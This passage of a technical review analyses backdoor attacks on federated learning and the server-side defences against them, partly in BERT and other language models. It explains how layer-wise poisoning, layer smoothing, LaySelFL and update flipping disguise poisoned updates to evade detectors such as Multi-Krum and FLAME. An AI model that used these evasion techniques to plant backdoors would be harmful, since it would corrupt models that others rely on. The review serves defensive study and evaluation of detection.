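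They also tried every possible pair of layers in ResNet18, which took more than twice as long as POLAR. This search gave success rates of 87% to 95% under Multi-Krum and the robust learning rate, about the same as POLAR's, so two well-chosen layers can evidently be enough to carry a backdoor.

Other recent attacks also choose layers to suit the backdoor. *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that looks for layers whose parameters differ between backdoored and honest models, poisons those layers, and clips the rest. Comparing parameters is a less direct test than substituting layers, because a layer can change a lot during malicious training even if the backdoor doesn't need the change. *Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, presents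 an attack that poisons specific layers to make a backdoor stealthier and more lasting. It reports high and persistent success on images and text, even when the attacker takes part only briefly.

### Why later layers, and when not

In image classifiers, the critical layers tend to be late ones. Zhuang and colleagues explain that early layers respond to edges and textures, while later layers combine these into objects and their parts. The early layers can already detect the edges of a trigger such as a small square in the corner of a picture, so the later layers mainly have to connect that combination of edges to the attacker's class.

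If this explanation is right, different kinds of trigger should depend on different layers, and they do. When the trigger was a photo filter that altered the look of the whole image, ResNet18 had three critical layers, all convolutional, and the final layer was not among them. When a second neural network generated varying triggers, 17 layers were critical. In the five-layer classifier, moving a fixed trigger to another part of the picture did not change which layers were critical.

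The number of critical layers also depends on how the attacker trains. With ordinary fixed triggers, ResNet18 had between four and ten critical layers, and the number was highest when the attacker used a low learning rate and trained for a long time. Many small steps may spread the backdoor over more of the network, although Zhuang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

The pattern differs again in language models. When Zhuang and colleagues trained BERT and DistilBERT to classify text, the critical layers included parts of the attention mechanism near the output, but not the final layer. In a two-layer LSTM that predicts the next word, the only critical layer was the encoder, where words enter the network. A layer's position is therefore a poor guide to whether a backdoor will depend on it, because the trigger, the task and the architecture all affect which layers are critical.

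### Where do networks memorise?

A related dispute is about where ordinary networks store examples they have to memorise, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "truck". A common view was that early layers learn general features and the last few layers memorise the exceptions. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by giving 10% of the training images random wrong labels and training three kinds of image classifier until they had learned those labels.

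Their first test is much like Zhuang and colleagues' second step. They took a trained network and replaced one layer with the same layer from an earlier stage of training. Before epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the network's predictions matched the wrong labels on fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images, so resetting a layer to that stage should erase whatever it memorised later. Yet resetting the final layers had little effect on the predictions for those images. The layers that did matter varied between networks and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

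In a second test, Maini and colleagues completely reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Since the reset layer was retrained without those images, the other layers must already have held the information.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the two sets of findings differ because they come from different tasks. A backdoor links one trigger to one label, while memorising many unrelated hard examples requires more changes to the network. This explanation is reasonable, but the tasks also differ in whether the network can learn a general rule. A backdoor works on new images that contain the trigger, so the network has learned such a rule, whereas Maini and colleagues' mislabelled images have nothing in common that it could use.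 Their results show that memorised exceptions need not be concentrated in the last layers, but they don't rule out a backdoor that depends on a few layers.

They did find memorisation concentrated in individual neurons. Switching off about five neurons on average was enough to make the network forget a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons for mislabelled images were scattered over many layers, and switching them off did less damage to accuracy on other images. The network thus memorised mislabelled images in neurons that mattered less for other images, within layers that all images used.

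Later research has not settled where in a network memorised content is stored. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. They then measured how much different combinations of changes to a layer's weights affect the network's output. Some combinations affect it a great deal and others hardly at all, and they kept only the most influential ones.

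In the first layer, keeping about 45 of these combinations preserved almost all of the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. The memorised content in that layer was mostly in directions that had little influence on the output overall. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose and fell together, so they could not be separated in this way.

If fixed-pattern backdoors behaved like memorised noise, this would count against the little-used idea, because they depend most reliably on the last layer of an image classifier. But Bernstein and colleagues did not test backdoors, and a trigger shared by thousands of images may affect the model differently from 500 unrelated images.

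By contrast, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the lower layers of the Pythia language models were most involved in learning to reproduce passages of training text word for word. They also found that training on other text tended to overwrite memorised passages that occurred many times in the data, but had little effect on rare ones. They infer that the rare passages occupy directions that the rest of training hardly affects. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Neurotoxin's backdoors last.

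Another study of language models reduced memorisation by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes an apparent gap between this result and studies that link memorisation to early layers. Both findings could be right if a model stores a passage in some layers and needs others to reproduce it. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), concludes that the location of memorisation "remains inconclusive" and varies with the task and architecture.

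## Do attacks confined to a few layers escape inspection?

Once an attacker has found the layers that a backdoor depends on, it can poison only those and leave the others looking like an honest client's. Zhuang and colleagues used this idea in an attack called layer-wise poisoning, and got most of its updates past two servers that stop nearly all ordinary backdoor attacks. Later experiments confirm that the attack works, but its updates were accepted much less often.

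### How the attacker assembles an update

The malicious client doesn't send the model that it trained on poisoned data. It puts together a new one. The layers it has chosen get malicious values, and every other layer gets the average of several honest models, which the malicious clients have trained on their own clean data and shared with one another. If $m_l$ is layer $l$ of the malicious model and $a_l$ is the same layer of the averaged honest one, the client submits

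$$\tilde w_l = \begin{cases} \lambda\, m_l + (1-\lambda)\, a_l & \text{if layer } l \text{ is chosen} \\ a_l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how malicious the chosen layers are. Zhuang and colleagues used 1 for ResNet18 and VGG19, which made the chosen layers fully malicious, and 0.5 for the five-layer clothing classifier. Values above 1 would turn the attack into a form of scaling.

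Before sending its model, the malicious client simulates the server's test on it. In place of the updates it cannot see, the client uses models that the other malicious clients trained honestly. If the model fails, the client poisons fewer layers and tries again. Even when the real server only averages the updates, the client assumes that the server filters them.

Using an average of honest models in the unpoisoned layers also offsets the poisoned layer's deviation. In the invented ten-layer network from earlier, each layer added 0.1 to an honest update's squared distance from the mean, and the poisoned layer added 0.4. The average of ten independent honest models has a tenth of a single model's squared distance from the mean. The nine clean layers therefore add 0.09 instead of 0.9, and the total is 0.49, compared with 1.0 for an honest client. The poisoned layer's squared distance could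 reach nine times the normal amount before the whole update was farther from the mean than a typical honest one.

### How many updates got through

Zhuang and colleagues kept their usual ten malicious clients out of 100 and trained for 200 rounds. Each round included ten clients, exactly one of them malicious. Half of that client's data carried the trigger, a 5×5-pixel square. The researchers trained ResNet18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and the five-layer CNN on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. In the non-IID runs, half the examples of each class went to one group of clients and the rest were spread over the other nine groups.

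The table shows the shares of malicious and honest updates that each server accepted.

| Model and data | Multi-Krum, malicious | Multi-Krum, honest | FLAME, malicious | FLAME, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, IID | 99.5% | 33.3% | 100% | 55.7% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 91.0% | 34.3% | 93.0% | 59.4% |
| ResNet18, IID | 94.4% | 34.0% | 99.0% | 58.8% |
| ResNet18, non-IID | 93.0% | 34.1% | 93.0% | 59.4% |
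| CNN, IID | 68.1% | 36.9% | 99.0% | 55.7% |
| CNN, non-IID | 78.1% | 35.8% | 100% | 55.7% |

On VGG19, between 91% and 100% of the malicious updates from the layer-confined attack passed, compared with at most 17% from an ordinary attack on the whole model. The layer-confined attack's average backdoor success under these two defences ranged from 61% to 95% across the three models, while the ordinary attack's stayed below 8% in every case. The 61% came from VGG19 with FLAME and non-IID data, where the server accepted 93% of the malicious updates, so getting past the server did not guarantee a strong backdoor.

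The low acceptance rates for honest clients are less serious than they look, because the defenses would have discarded many honest updates even with no attacker present. Multi-Krum kept four of the ten updates in every round. With nine honest clients, that gives an honest acceptance rate of 44% if all four updates are honest and 33% if one is malicious. FLAME's smallest permitted cluster had six members, so a cluster of that size with one malicious member includes five of the nine honest clients, or 56%.

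### Accepted more often than honest clients

Even allowing for these quotas, the malicious clients' updates were accepted suspiciously often. If Multi-Krum picked at random, it would accept any given update 40% of the time. Each malicious client took part in about 20 of the 200 rounds, and on VGG19 with IID data it would usually have been accepted every time. An honest client with a one-in-three chance per round would have about a one in 3.5 billion chance of being accepted all 20 times. Under FLAME, the corresponding chance is about one in 120,000.

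A server that kept records could look for clients whose updates are always accepted, or for updates that are closer to the centre than honest training normally produces. Zhuang and colleagues did not try either test. Both would probably work best on IID data, where acceptance is largely random. When data differs between clients, an honest client with very typical data may be accepted nearly every time, and the server would have to tell it apart from an attacker. The attacker could also adapt by moving its update farther from the mean. In the invented network, it could double the squared distance and still look like an ordinary client.

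### What makes the updates pass

The attack poisons only some layers, fills the rest with an average, and poisons fewer layers if a simulated server rejects the update. Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack without the second step and then without the third, using ResNet18 and non-IID data. They do not name the server's aggregation rule, but the full attack's acceptance rate matches their result for Multi-Krum.

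| Averaging in the other layers | Dropping layers after simulated rejection | Malicious acceptance | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.8% | 87.6% |
| No | Yes | 66.5% | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 76.0% | 87.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 90.7% |

(The paper's text attributes these results to VGG19, but the table gives ResNet18.)

With neither disguise, the server accepted 51.8% of the malicious updates, compared with 3% for the ordinary attack on the same model under Multi-Krum. If the first figure was also measured under Multi-Krum, confining the poison to a few layers accounts for roughly half of the attack's stealth, and imitating honest clients accounts for the other half. The earlier control with randomly chosen layers also suggests that confinement helps malicious updates escape detection, because FLAME accepted nearly all of them.

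The 51.8% acceptance rate is still odd because it exceeds the 40% expected by chance. Without averaging, the unpoisoned layers come from the client's own honest model, so the complete update should look slightly worse than an honest one. Zhuang and colleagues don't explain the higher rate.

The last column matters more for a defender. Acceptance rose from 52% to 93%, yet the backdoor's success hardly changed, so the attacker evidently doesn't need most of its updates to pass. In another test on ResNet18, the attack worked when 2% of clients were malicious (one malicious update every five rounds) but failed at 1% (one every ten). Zhuang and colleagues suggest that at 1% averaging neutralised the backdoor between attacks. Judging by these rates, a server facing one malicious client per round would have to reject roughly 80% to 90% of the malicious updates to stop the attack.

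### Changing few weights is not enough

Subnet replacement, which Qi and colleagues designed in 2022 to attack models that had already been trained, changes about 3% of the weights in ResNet18. The attacker overwrites a narrow chain of neurons, running from the input to the output, with one that responds only to the trigger. If sparsity alone made changes hard to detect, this attack should be hard to detect too.

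Zhuang and colleagues used it in federated learning with their usual ten malicious clients. The table gives average backdoor success.

| Server's rule and data | Subnet replacement | Layer-wise poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, IID | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Plain averaging, non-IID | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Multi-Krum, IID | 2.6% | 95.2% |
| Multi-Krum, non-IID | 3.5% | 93.6% |
| FLAME, IID | 4.4% | 98.2% |
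| FLAME, non-IID | 4.8% | 89.5% |

Subnet replacement was the stronger attack when the server inspected nothing, but it was useless against both defences. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this failure to distance, since the attack changes few weights but changes them by a lot. Suppose that 3% of the weights move ten times as far as they would in an honest update, and the other 97% move normally. The squared length is then 0.97 + 0.03 × 100, or almost four times an honest update's. Attacks that overwrite weights have this problem, which attacks that train weights from their current values usually avoid.

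The comparison shows that a server can detect some changes confined to a small part of the model. It doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because subnet replacement changes weights in nearly every layer and doesn't make the other weights resemble those of other clients.

### Keeping the whole model close

Could an attacker skip the choice of layers and just keep the entire model from straying? Zhuang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the malicious client's training. The client minimised

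$$\beta \times \text{loss on poisoned data} + (1-\beta) \times \lVert w_{malicious} - w_{global} \rVert$$

so a smaller $\beta$ held the model more tightly to the global one. They used ResNet18 with IID data. The first row below is layer-wise poisoning, for comparison.

| Attack | Success, plain averaging | Acceptance, Multi-Krum | Success, Multi-Krum | Acceptance, FLAME | Success, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
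| Layer-wise poisoning | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 89.9% |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 92.7% | 0% | 3.2% | 66.2% | 94.1% |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | 83.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 78.3% | 28.2% |
| Penalty, β = 0.001 | 3.8% | 0% | 3.1% | 84.5% | 3.8% |

Against FLAME, the mildest penalty produced a more successful backdoor than layer-wise poisoning did. (The paper's text reports the same success for β = 0.01, but the table gives 28.2%.) As the penalty tightened, the server accepted more of the attacker's updates, but the backdoor in them weakened. At the lowest setting, the server accepted 84.5% of the updates, but they were of no use to the attacker.

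Multi-Krum rejected all the penalised updates, even those too weak to carry a backdoor, possibly because the penalty pulls the model towards the old global model. Honest clients all move away from that model, partly in the same direction. Let the shared part of their updates have squared length $C$ and each client's individual part squared length $S$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $2S$, while a client that barely moves is $C + S$ from each of them. That client is therefore farther from the honest updates than they are from each other whenever $C$ is larger than $S$. Pulling towards an average of honest models avoids this problem because the average includes the shared movement.

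A similar limit on distance did help IBA, which uses a learned trigger, succeed against Multi-Krum. Perhaps a trigger fitted to the existing model requires so little change to it that the client can otherwise train much like an honest one.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, describe the same trade-off in existing attacks. The strongest are often detectable, and the stealthier ones lose much of their effect. Their remedy, as the title indicates, is to align gradients in a way that adapts to each layer.

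### Sending the backdoor in reverse

Layer-wise poisoning had a 0% success rate in one setting, the small CNN with the robust learning rate. That rule reverses the average update on weights where the clients' votes are close. Zhuang and colleagues reasoned that these included the weights carrying the backdoor, so the server was reversing the attack.

Their answer, layer-wise flipping, is to send the opposite of the intended change. If $w$ is the global model and $w_{m2b}$ is the honest copy with the malicious critical layers moved in, the client submits

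$$w - (w_{m2b} - w)$$

and relies on the server to reverse it again. Suppose that the attacker wants a weight to rise. It votes to lower it, the ten clients split five to five, and the server reverses the average, which turns the attacker's contribution into a rise. But if the split is eight to two, the server applies the average as it stands, and the attacker has pushed the weight away from the backdoor.

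On the CNN, flipping raised the average success rate from zero to 66% with non-IID data and 41% with IID data, compared with 15% and 5% for the ordinary attack. The server's robust learning rate helped the attack by reversing a considerable share of the CNN's weights. This happened even in a run with no malicious clients, because honest clients often disagree.

Flipping failed in the larger models, VGG19 and ResNet18, with average success below 1% on both. Zhuang and colleagues explain that the server did not reverse the relevant weights in these models, so the flipped update stayed flipped. For the same reason, the unflipped attack worked well on them, with average success between 72% and 89%. The ordinary attack also worked well, at 61% to 77%, which suggests that this defence did little to protect the larger models.

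An attacker choosing between the two versions therefore has to know which rule the server uses and how that rule behaves on the particular model. If the attacker chooses wrongly, the backdoor hardly ever works.

### Where layer-wise poisoning is weak

Results varied most with FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed from the server's own clean data. With non-IID data, layer-wise poisoning averaged 65% success on VGG19 and 72% on ResNet18, with standard deviations over five runs of 32 and 29 percentage points. The ordinary attack averaged 67% and 76%, so the attacker gained nothing by selecting layers in these larger models. FLTrust did little to stop either attack, even though Zhuang and colleagues gave its server 300 clean examples instead of the original 100.

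On the small CNN with plain averaging and non-IID data, the ordinary attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and layer-wise poisoning only 79%. The CNN's critical layer holds nearly all of its weights, so few unmodified weights remain to mask the change. In tests with IID data, both Multi-Krum and FLAME detected the attack when its chosen layers were much more than half malicious, so the attacker mixed in an equal part of the honest average. This dilution was the main reason the attack escaped detection in this network. Halving a layer's deviation cuts its squared distance to a quarter, but it also weakens the backdoor.

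With non-IID data, the ordinary attack also beat layer-wise poisoning on VGG19 under two other defences. The averages were 95% and 87% under FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and 94% and 70% under FLARE, which compares models' internal representations of a few clean examples. With IID data, both defences stopped the ordinary attack but not the layer-wise one.

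Zhuang and colleagues say that their attacks get past defences without reducing main-task accuracy, but their tables show some losses. Under FLAME, accuracy was three to six percentage points lower with layer-wise poisoning than with the ordinary attack in all four tests on the larger models. FLAME rejected most or all of the ordinary attack's updates, so those runs reasonably approximate training without an attacker. On VGG19 with non-IID data, accuracy was 62.9% with the ordinary attack and 56.9% with layer-wise poisoning. Under Multi-Krum in the same setting, accuracy was higher with layer-wise poisoning, at 69.3% compared with 58.9%.

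Very uneven data also weakened the attack. When 70% or 80% of each class went to one group of clients, layer-wise poisoning stopped working under Multi-Krum. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the model's accuracy on ordinary images was below 40%. FLAME still failed to stop the attack at 80%.

The attack also needs repeated access. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not tolerate a large scaling factor, such as the 100 used in earlier single-round attacks, when the server measures distance strictly. A moderate factor was effective against Flip, a different type of defence that reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them. Flip suppressed layer-wise poisoning at normal strength, but when the malicious layers were scaled up by a factor of five, the backdoor came back each time the model had unlearned it. Its average success rate was about 60%.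 Adding Multi-Krum to Flip stopped the older scaling attack but not this one.

### The Layer Smoothing Attack

The acceptance rates above come from the researchers who designed the attack, and other groups have not matched them. When Yu and colleagues compared the attack with POLAR, Multi-Krum accepted 39% of the attack's updates to VGG19, compared with 91% in the original results. Foroughi and colleagues got low rates under FLAME when they ran the attack beside their own Layer Smoothing Attack, which briefly retrains the transplanted layers to fit the honest ones. The table shows how often FLAME accepted malicious updates, with Zhuang and colleagues' non-IID results in the first column.

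| Model | Layer-wise poisoning, original | Layer-wise poisoning, rerun | Layer Smoothing Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.0% | 57.0% | 89.5% |
| VGG19 | 93.0% | 65.5% | 97.0% |
| CNN | 100% | 46.5% | 97.0% |

Smoothing made the updates much harder to detect than in the rerun, but it made no consistent difference compared with the original results. Foroughi and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. It could come from a detail of the averaging or of the simulated server, since both had large effects in the ablation. Their attack also stops adding layers once the backdoor works 80% as well as in the malicious copy, whereas Zhuang and colleagues continued to 95%. Poisoning fewer layers would itself make an update less conspicuous.

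Higher acceptance helped the attacker surprisingly little. On the CNN, acceptance doubled, but backdoor success under FLAME rose only from 65.6% to 66.3%. On VGG19, success rose from 92.5% to 93.0%. Only ResNet18 showed a large gain, from 82.1% to 97.0%, but smoothing gave nearly the same gain there under plain averaging, which rejects nothing, so the retraining step probably made the backdoor itself stronger. The best evidence of improved stealth comes from VGG19 under Multi-Krum, where success rose from 56.8% to 88.1%, a much larger gain than under plain averaging. Foroughi and colleagues report no acceptance rates for Multi-Krum that would confirm this.

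They describe the success rates in their comparison with older attacks as coming from the best run, but the figures for the ordinary attack and DBA under plain averaging, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME are identical to the averages that Zhuang and colleagues published. Comparing the new attack's best run with the older attacks' averages makes the new attack look stronger. The difference is too small to change the conclusion about FLAME, against which the ordinary attack's success rate on ResNet18 was 7%.

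It is also uncertain how much the attack lowers main-task accuracy. In one table comparing ResNet18 with and without the attack, accuracy falls by at most two points, and ResNet18 with FLTrust reaches 75.2% under attack. In another table, the same combination reaches only 70.0%, almost five points below the model trained without an attacker.

Foroughi and colleagues tested plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean (which discards the extreme values for each weight), Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME. None of these treats one layer differently from another. They conclude that future defences must take account of layers.

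### LaySelFL

Li and colleagues observe that a backdoored model differs most from clean ones early in the attack, before the global model has absorbed any of the backdoor, so a server can detect it most easily then. Their attack, LaySelFL, is meant to remove this early difference. Besides choosing layers by their parameter differences and clipping the rest, as described earlier, it penalises distance from the global model during training. They report that LaySelFL made attacks 25% more effective and reduced the effectiveness of defences to 4%.

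An online summary of Li and colleagues' paper explains these percentages. The defences counted as blocking an attack if they kept its success rate below 10%. They blocked 26.6% of the attacks without LaySelFL and 4% with it. A backdoor that works 11% of the time would therefore count as having escaped, although in a ten-class task that is about what random guessing achieves. Some of the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters:

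| Server's rule | Trigger | Success without LaySelFL | Success with LaySelFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Optimised | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| Multi-Krum | Fixed | 3.0% | 53.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | Optimised | 1.4% | 76.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | Fixed | 4.2% | 18.4% |
| FoolsGold | Fixed | 98.4% | 55.2% |
| AlignIns | Optimised | 100% | 93.3% |

LaySelFL made the attack far more successful with an optimised trigger under Multi-Krum. With a fixed trigger under Multi-Metrics, the backdoor still failed four times out of five. LaySelFL reduced the attack's success by nearly half where the server wasn't stopping it anyway, as with FoolsGold. The attacker was also unusually strong, controlling six of the 19 clients, compared with one in ten in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments.

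LaySelFL may poison most of a network's layers over several rounds. By default it marks 60 layers of ResNet18 as sensitive, and Zhuang and colleagues count 62 in the whole network. The two papers may count differently, because a saved model also contains the running averages. LaySelFL divides the sensitive layers into groups and poisons one group per round, so each update poisons only some of them.

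In the ablation, with a fixed trigger and four malicious clients, the full attack succeeded 54% of the time under Multi-Krum. Removing the part that rotates the layers and penalises distance raised the success rate to 96%, and from 28% to 92% under Multi-Metrics. According to the summary, the reduced version fails against some distance-based defences, especially on street-number images, so the full attack is weaker in some settings but works in more of them. No version poisoned randomly chosen layers, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributes. The tests covered plain averaging, RFA, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, Multi-Metrics and AlignIns, so LaySelFL too has not been tested against a server that inspects each layer separately.

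## Can a server catch these attacks by examining layers or weights separately?

If a server summarizes each update in a few overall numbers, an attacker can offset a large change in one layer with small changes in the others. Testing every layer or weight separately would prevent this. An early attempt failed to stop layer-wise poisoning, but a more elaborate one, FedSurrogate, succeeded in its designers' tests.

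### Running Multi-Krum on each layer

Zhuang and colleagues made the early attempt themselves, to see whether a server that knew about their attack could stop it. They ran Multi-Krum, which they considered the most effective existing defence against the attack, on one layer at a time. For each layer, the server compares the ten clients' versions, keeps those closest to one another and averages them, so it may accept one layer from a client and reject another.

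The table shows how often the backdoor succeeded under each version of the rule.

| Model and data | Multi-Krum on whole updates | Multi-Krum on each layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, IID | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| ResNet18, non-IID | 90.1% | 52.4% |
| VGG19, IID | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 75.9% | 64.3% |

The layer-wise version did noticeably better only on non-IID data, where the backdoor still worked more than half the time. On ResNet18, main-task accuracy was also two to three points lower.

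One reason for the failure is that some poisoned layers look normal. In ResNet18, the malicious version of the final layer was clearly farther from the others, but the malicious convolutional layers were almost as close as honest ones. Those convolutional layers passed the check and carried the backdoor into the global model. This fits the earlier finding that the attack still works after losing 60% of its critical layers.

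The server also made poor use of its best evidence, an abnormal final layer. When it found one, it discarded that layer but still accepted others from the same client, although rejecting the whole update would have removed the convolutional layers too. The filter may also have been lenient. Under the paper's formula and the setting from its main experiments, the server would keep eight of the ten versions of each layer, whereas ordinary Multi-Krum kept only four updates.

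### How FedSurrogate works

The defence in *FedSurrogate* uses a few layers to judge the client as a whole. In each round, the server first measures how much the clients disagree about the direction in which each layer should move. With $N$ clients there are $P = N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and the score for layer $\ell$ is the average cosine distance over all of them:

$$d_\ell = 1 - \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(\Delta_i^\ell,\ \Delta_j^\ell\big)$$

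Here $\Delta_i^\ell$ is the part of client $i$'s update for layer $\ell$. The distance between two clients is one minus the cosine of the angle between their updates to that layer, so it is 0 if the updates point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. The server divides each layer's score by the round's median score and selects the five highest-scoring layers. It then groups the clients by the direction of their updates on only those five layers. The largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the provisional trusted set, and the server treats all other clients as suspects.

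The reasoning is that malicious clients pull some layers towards the backdoor and honest clients don't. But clients can also disagree because their data differs, and the score can't be used to tell the two causes apart. Suppose that four of 20 clients are malicious, so that 120 of the 190 pairs are honest, 64 are mixed and six are malicious. Suppose also that the distances in a poisoned layer are 0.6 for honest pairs, 1.0 for mixed pairs and 0.2 for malicious pairs. The layer's score is then 0.72. An unpoisoned layer on which all clients differ by 0.75 because of their data would rank higher. If there were ten clients and only one was malicious, the poisoned layer would score only 0.68.

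Grouping clients this way makes mistakes in both directions, so a second stage reviews them. It uses a fixed set of middle and late layers, which makes scores comparable from round to round. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average update on those layers, client $j$'s score is

$$s_j = \cos\big(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta,\ \bar\Delta\big)$$

The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages each client's score over the rounds. It removes trusted clients with unusually high averages and rescues suspects whose average is at or below both 0.4 and the suspects' median.

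The paper describes high values of this score as typical of honest clients, but its rules treat them as suspicious. The rules might work anyway because the formula gives a high score to a client that moves farther than average in the direction everyone is moving. In these experiments, the malicious clients made more training passes per round than the honest ones. The second stage may therefore partly detect extra training, which an attacker could avoid.

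In the third stage, the server repairs the updates it still considers malicious by replacing the five selected layers with the same layers from the most similar trusted client. It keeps the other layers. In the average, a repaired update counts 0.3 times as much as a normal one, and a rescued client's update counts 0.7 times as much. An honest client that the server wrongly rejects therefore still contributes something. But if a malicious client's poison lies outside the five layers, it also stays in the average, though it counts for less.

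### How well FedSurrogate performed

The main experiments covered an ordinary backdoor attack, DBA and Neurotoxin on four image datasets, with non-IID data and four malicious clients among 20. Backdoor success stayed at or below about 2.1%. The false-positive rate, the share of honest updates wrongly rejected, stayed below 10%, compared with 31% to 32% for FLAME, the nearest comparably effective defence.

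A separate test covered layer-wise poisoning, which is not one of those three attacks, and two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In the first, the malicious client also trains an honest model and penalises any difference in direction between each layer of its malicious model and the same layer of the honest one. The second does the same, then keeps malicious values only in the few layers where the two models are most alike. The table gives results for FedSurrogate on CIFAR-10.

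| Attack | Backdoor success | Malicious acceptance | False positives | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 87.9% |
| Neurotoxin | 2.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 86.9% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 1.1% | 4.5% | 16.4% | 84.7% |
| Aligned in every layer | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.9% | 87.5% |
| Aligned, few layers poisoned | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 87.6% |

The server stopped layer-wise poisoning but rejected 16.4% of honest updates, above the headline limit of 10%. The paper attributes the high rejection rate to the small number of poisoned layers, which makes malicious clients harder to separate from honest ones. On CIFAR-100, the server rejected 1.8% of honest updates under the same attack, and the backdoor succeeded 0.2% of the time.

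These figures are encouraging, since FLAME and Multi-Krum accepted over 90% of the attack's updates to the larger models in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. But *FedSurrogate* doesn't report how well layer-wise poisoning or the two defence-aware attacks worked without a defence. The second defence-aware attack is probably weak, because it poisons the layers where poisoning is easiest to hide rather than those the backdoor needs.

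It is also unclear how much of the improvement over FLAME comes from examining layers. With 20 clients, FLAME's cluster must have at least eleven members. If it accepts only eleven honest clients, it rejects the other five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%, which is almost exactly the rate in the paper. FedSurrogate's first stage has the same minimum, but its second stage can readmit rejected clients. In the ablation, this rescue step added 1.56 points of main-task accuracy, more than any other component. The paper doesn't report a comparable test of using five selected layers instead of the whole update.

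FedSurrogate also doesn't have the lowest false-positive rate in every test, although the paper says it does. Both FedSurrogate and FoolsGold stopped the Neurotoxin backdoor on CIFAR-100, but FedSurrogate rejected 7.9% of honest clients, while FoolsGold wrongly down-weighted 1.0%.

The defence still depends on an honest majority. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack's success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15% with 40% malicious and 75% with 45%.

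### Why finer tests raise more false alarms

A server that runs more tests has more chances to wrongly flag an honest client. Suppose it tests each of ResNet18's 62 layers separately, and each test wrongly flags 1% of honest updates. If the tests are independent, an honest update has a 46% chance of failing at least one. To bring that down to 5%, each test could flag only about 0.08% of honest updates. If honest values follow a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from about 2.6 standard deviations to 3.35.

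With few clients, some tests can't be that strict. Among ten values, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, because an outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. A server that tested ten clients this way would never flag any of them at a threshold of 3.35. It could compare each client with the other nine, or use medians, but it would still be estimating the probability of a very rare event from a handful of examples. The problem is much worse for individual weights, because there are millions of them.

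FedSurrogate avoids most of this by combining its five chosen layers into a single comparison. Averaging scores over many rounds further reduces chance errors and, according to the paper, separates persistent attackers from honest clients whose unusual data makes them look suspicious for a while. But an honest client's data may stay unusual the whole time it takes part, and averaging over more rounds won't clear that client of suspicion.

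The threshold is also hard to choose. When the researchers varied FedSurrogate's threshold of 0.4 on CIFAR-10, false positives fell from 24.7% at 0.1 to about 15% at 0.3 and 3.7% at 0.4. At 0.5, the server began to miss more attackers. The researchers could find the best setting because they knew which clients were malicious. A real server lacks that information, and choosing 0.3 instead of 0.4 could give it about four times as many false positives.

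Tests of individual weights also have trouble with disagreement among honest clients. In *FedSurrogate*'s experiments, AlignIns, which includes a sign test, stopped the ordinary attack on IID CIFAR-10 but not on non-IID data.

### Restricting which weights can change

A server can limit what any client can change instead of judging clients. SparseFed (2022) clips the updates, combines them and applies only the largest coordinates of the result. If a backdoor sits in weights that honest clients barely move, most of it should never reach the global model. SparseFed weakened the Neurotoxin attack but did not stop it.

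Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop SparseFed, call it "almost designed specifically to counter Neurotoxin". Neurotoxin's backdoor still outlasted the ordinary attack's in their next-word prediction test.

They don't explain what got through, but the weights the attacker avoids need not be the same ones the server accepts. If the attacker avoids the busiest 1% of weights and the server applies changes to the top 10%, the attacker can change the remaining 9% and the server will apply those changes. The server also ranks weights by a combined update that includes the attacker's contribution, so a weight can pass the filter because the attacker changed it.

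SparseFed's selection step needs only the combined update, so it can still work with secure aggregation. However, it probably makes the model less accurate for honest clients with rare data. A change that only one client in a thousand needs will be small in the average, so the server will discard it along with the attacker's.

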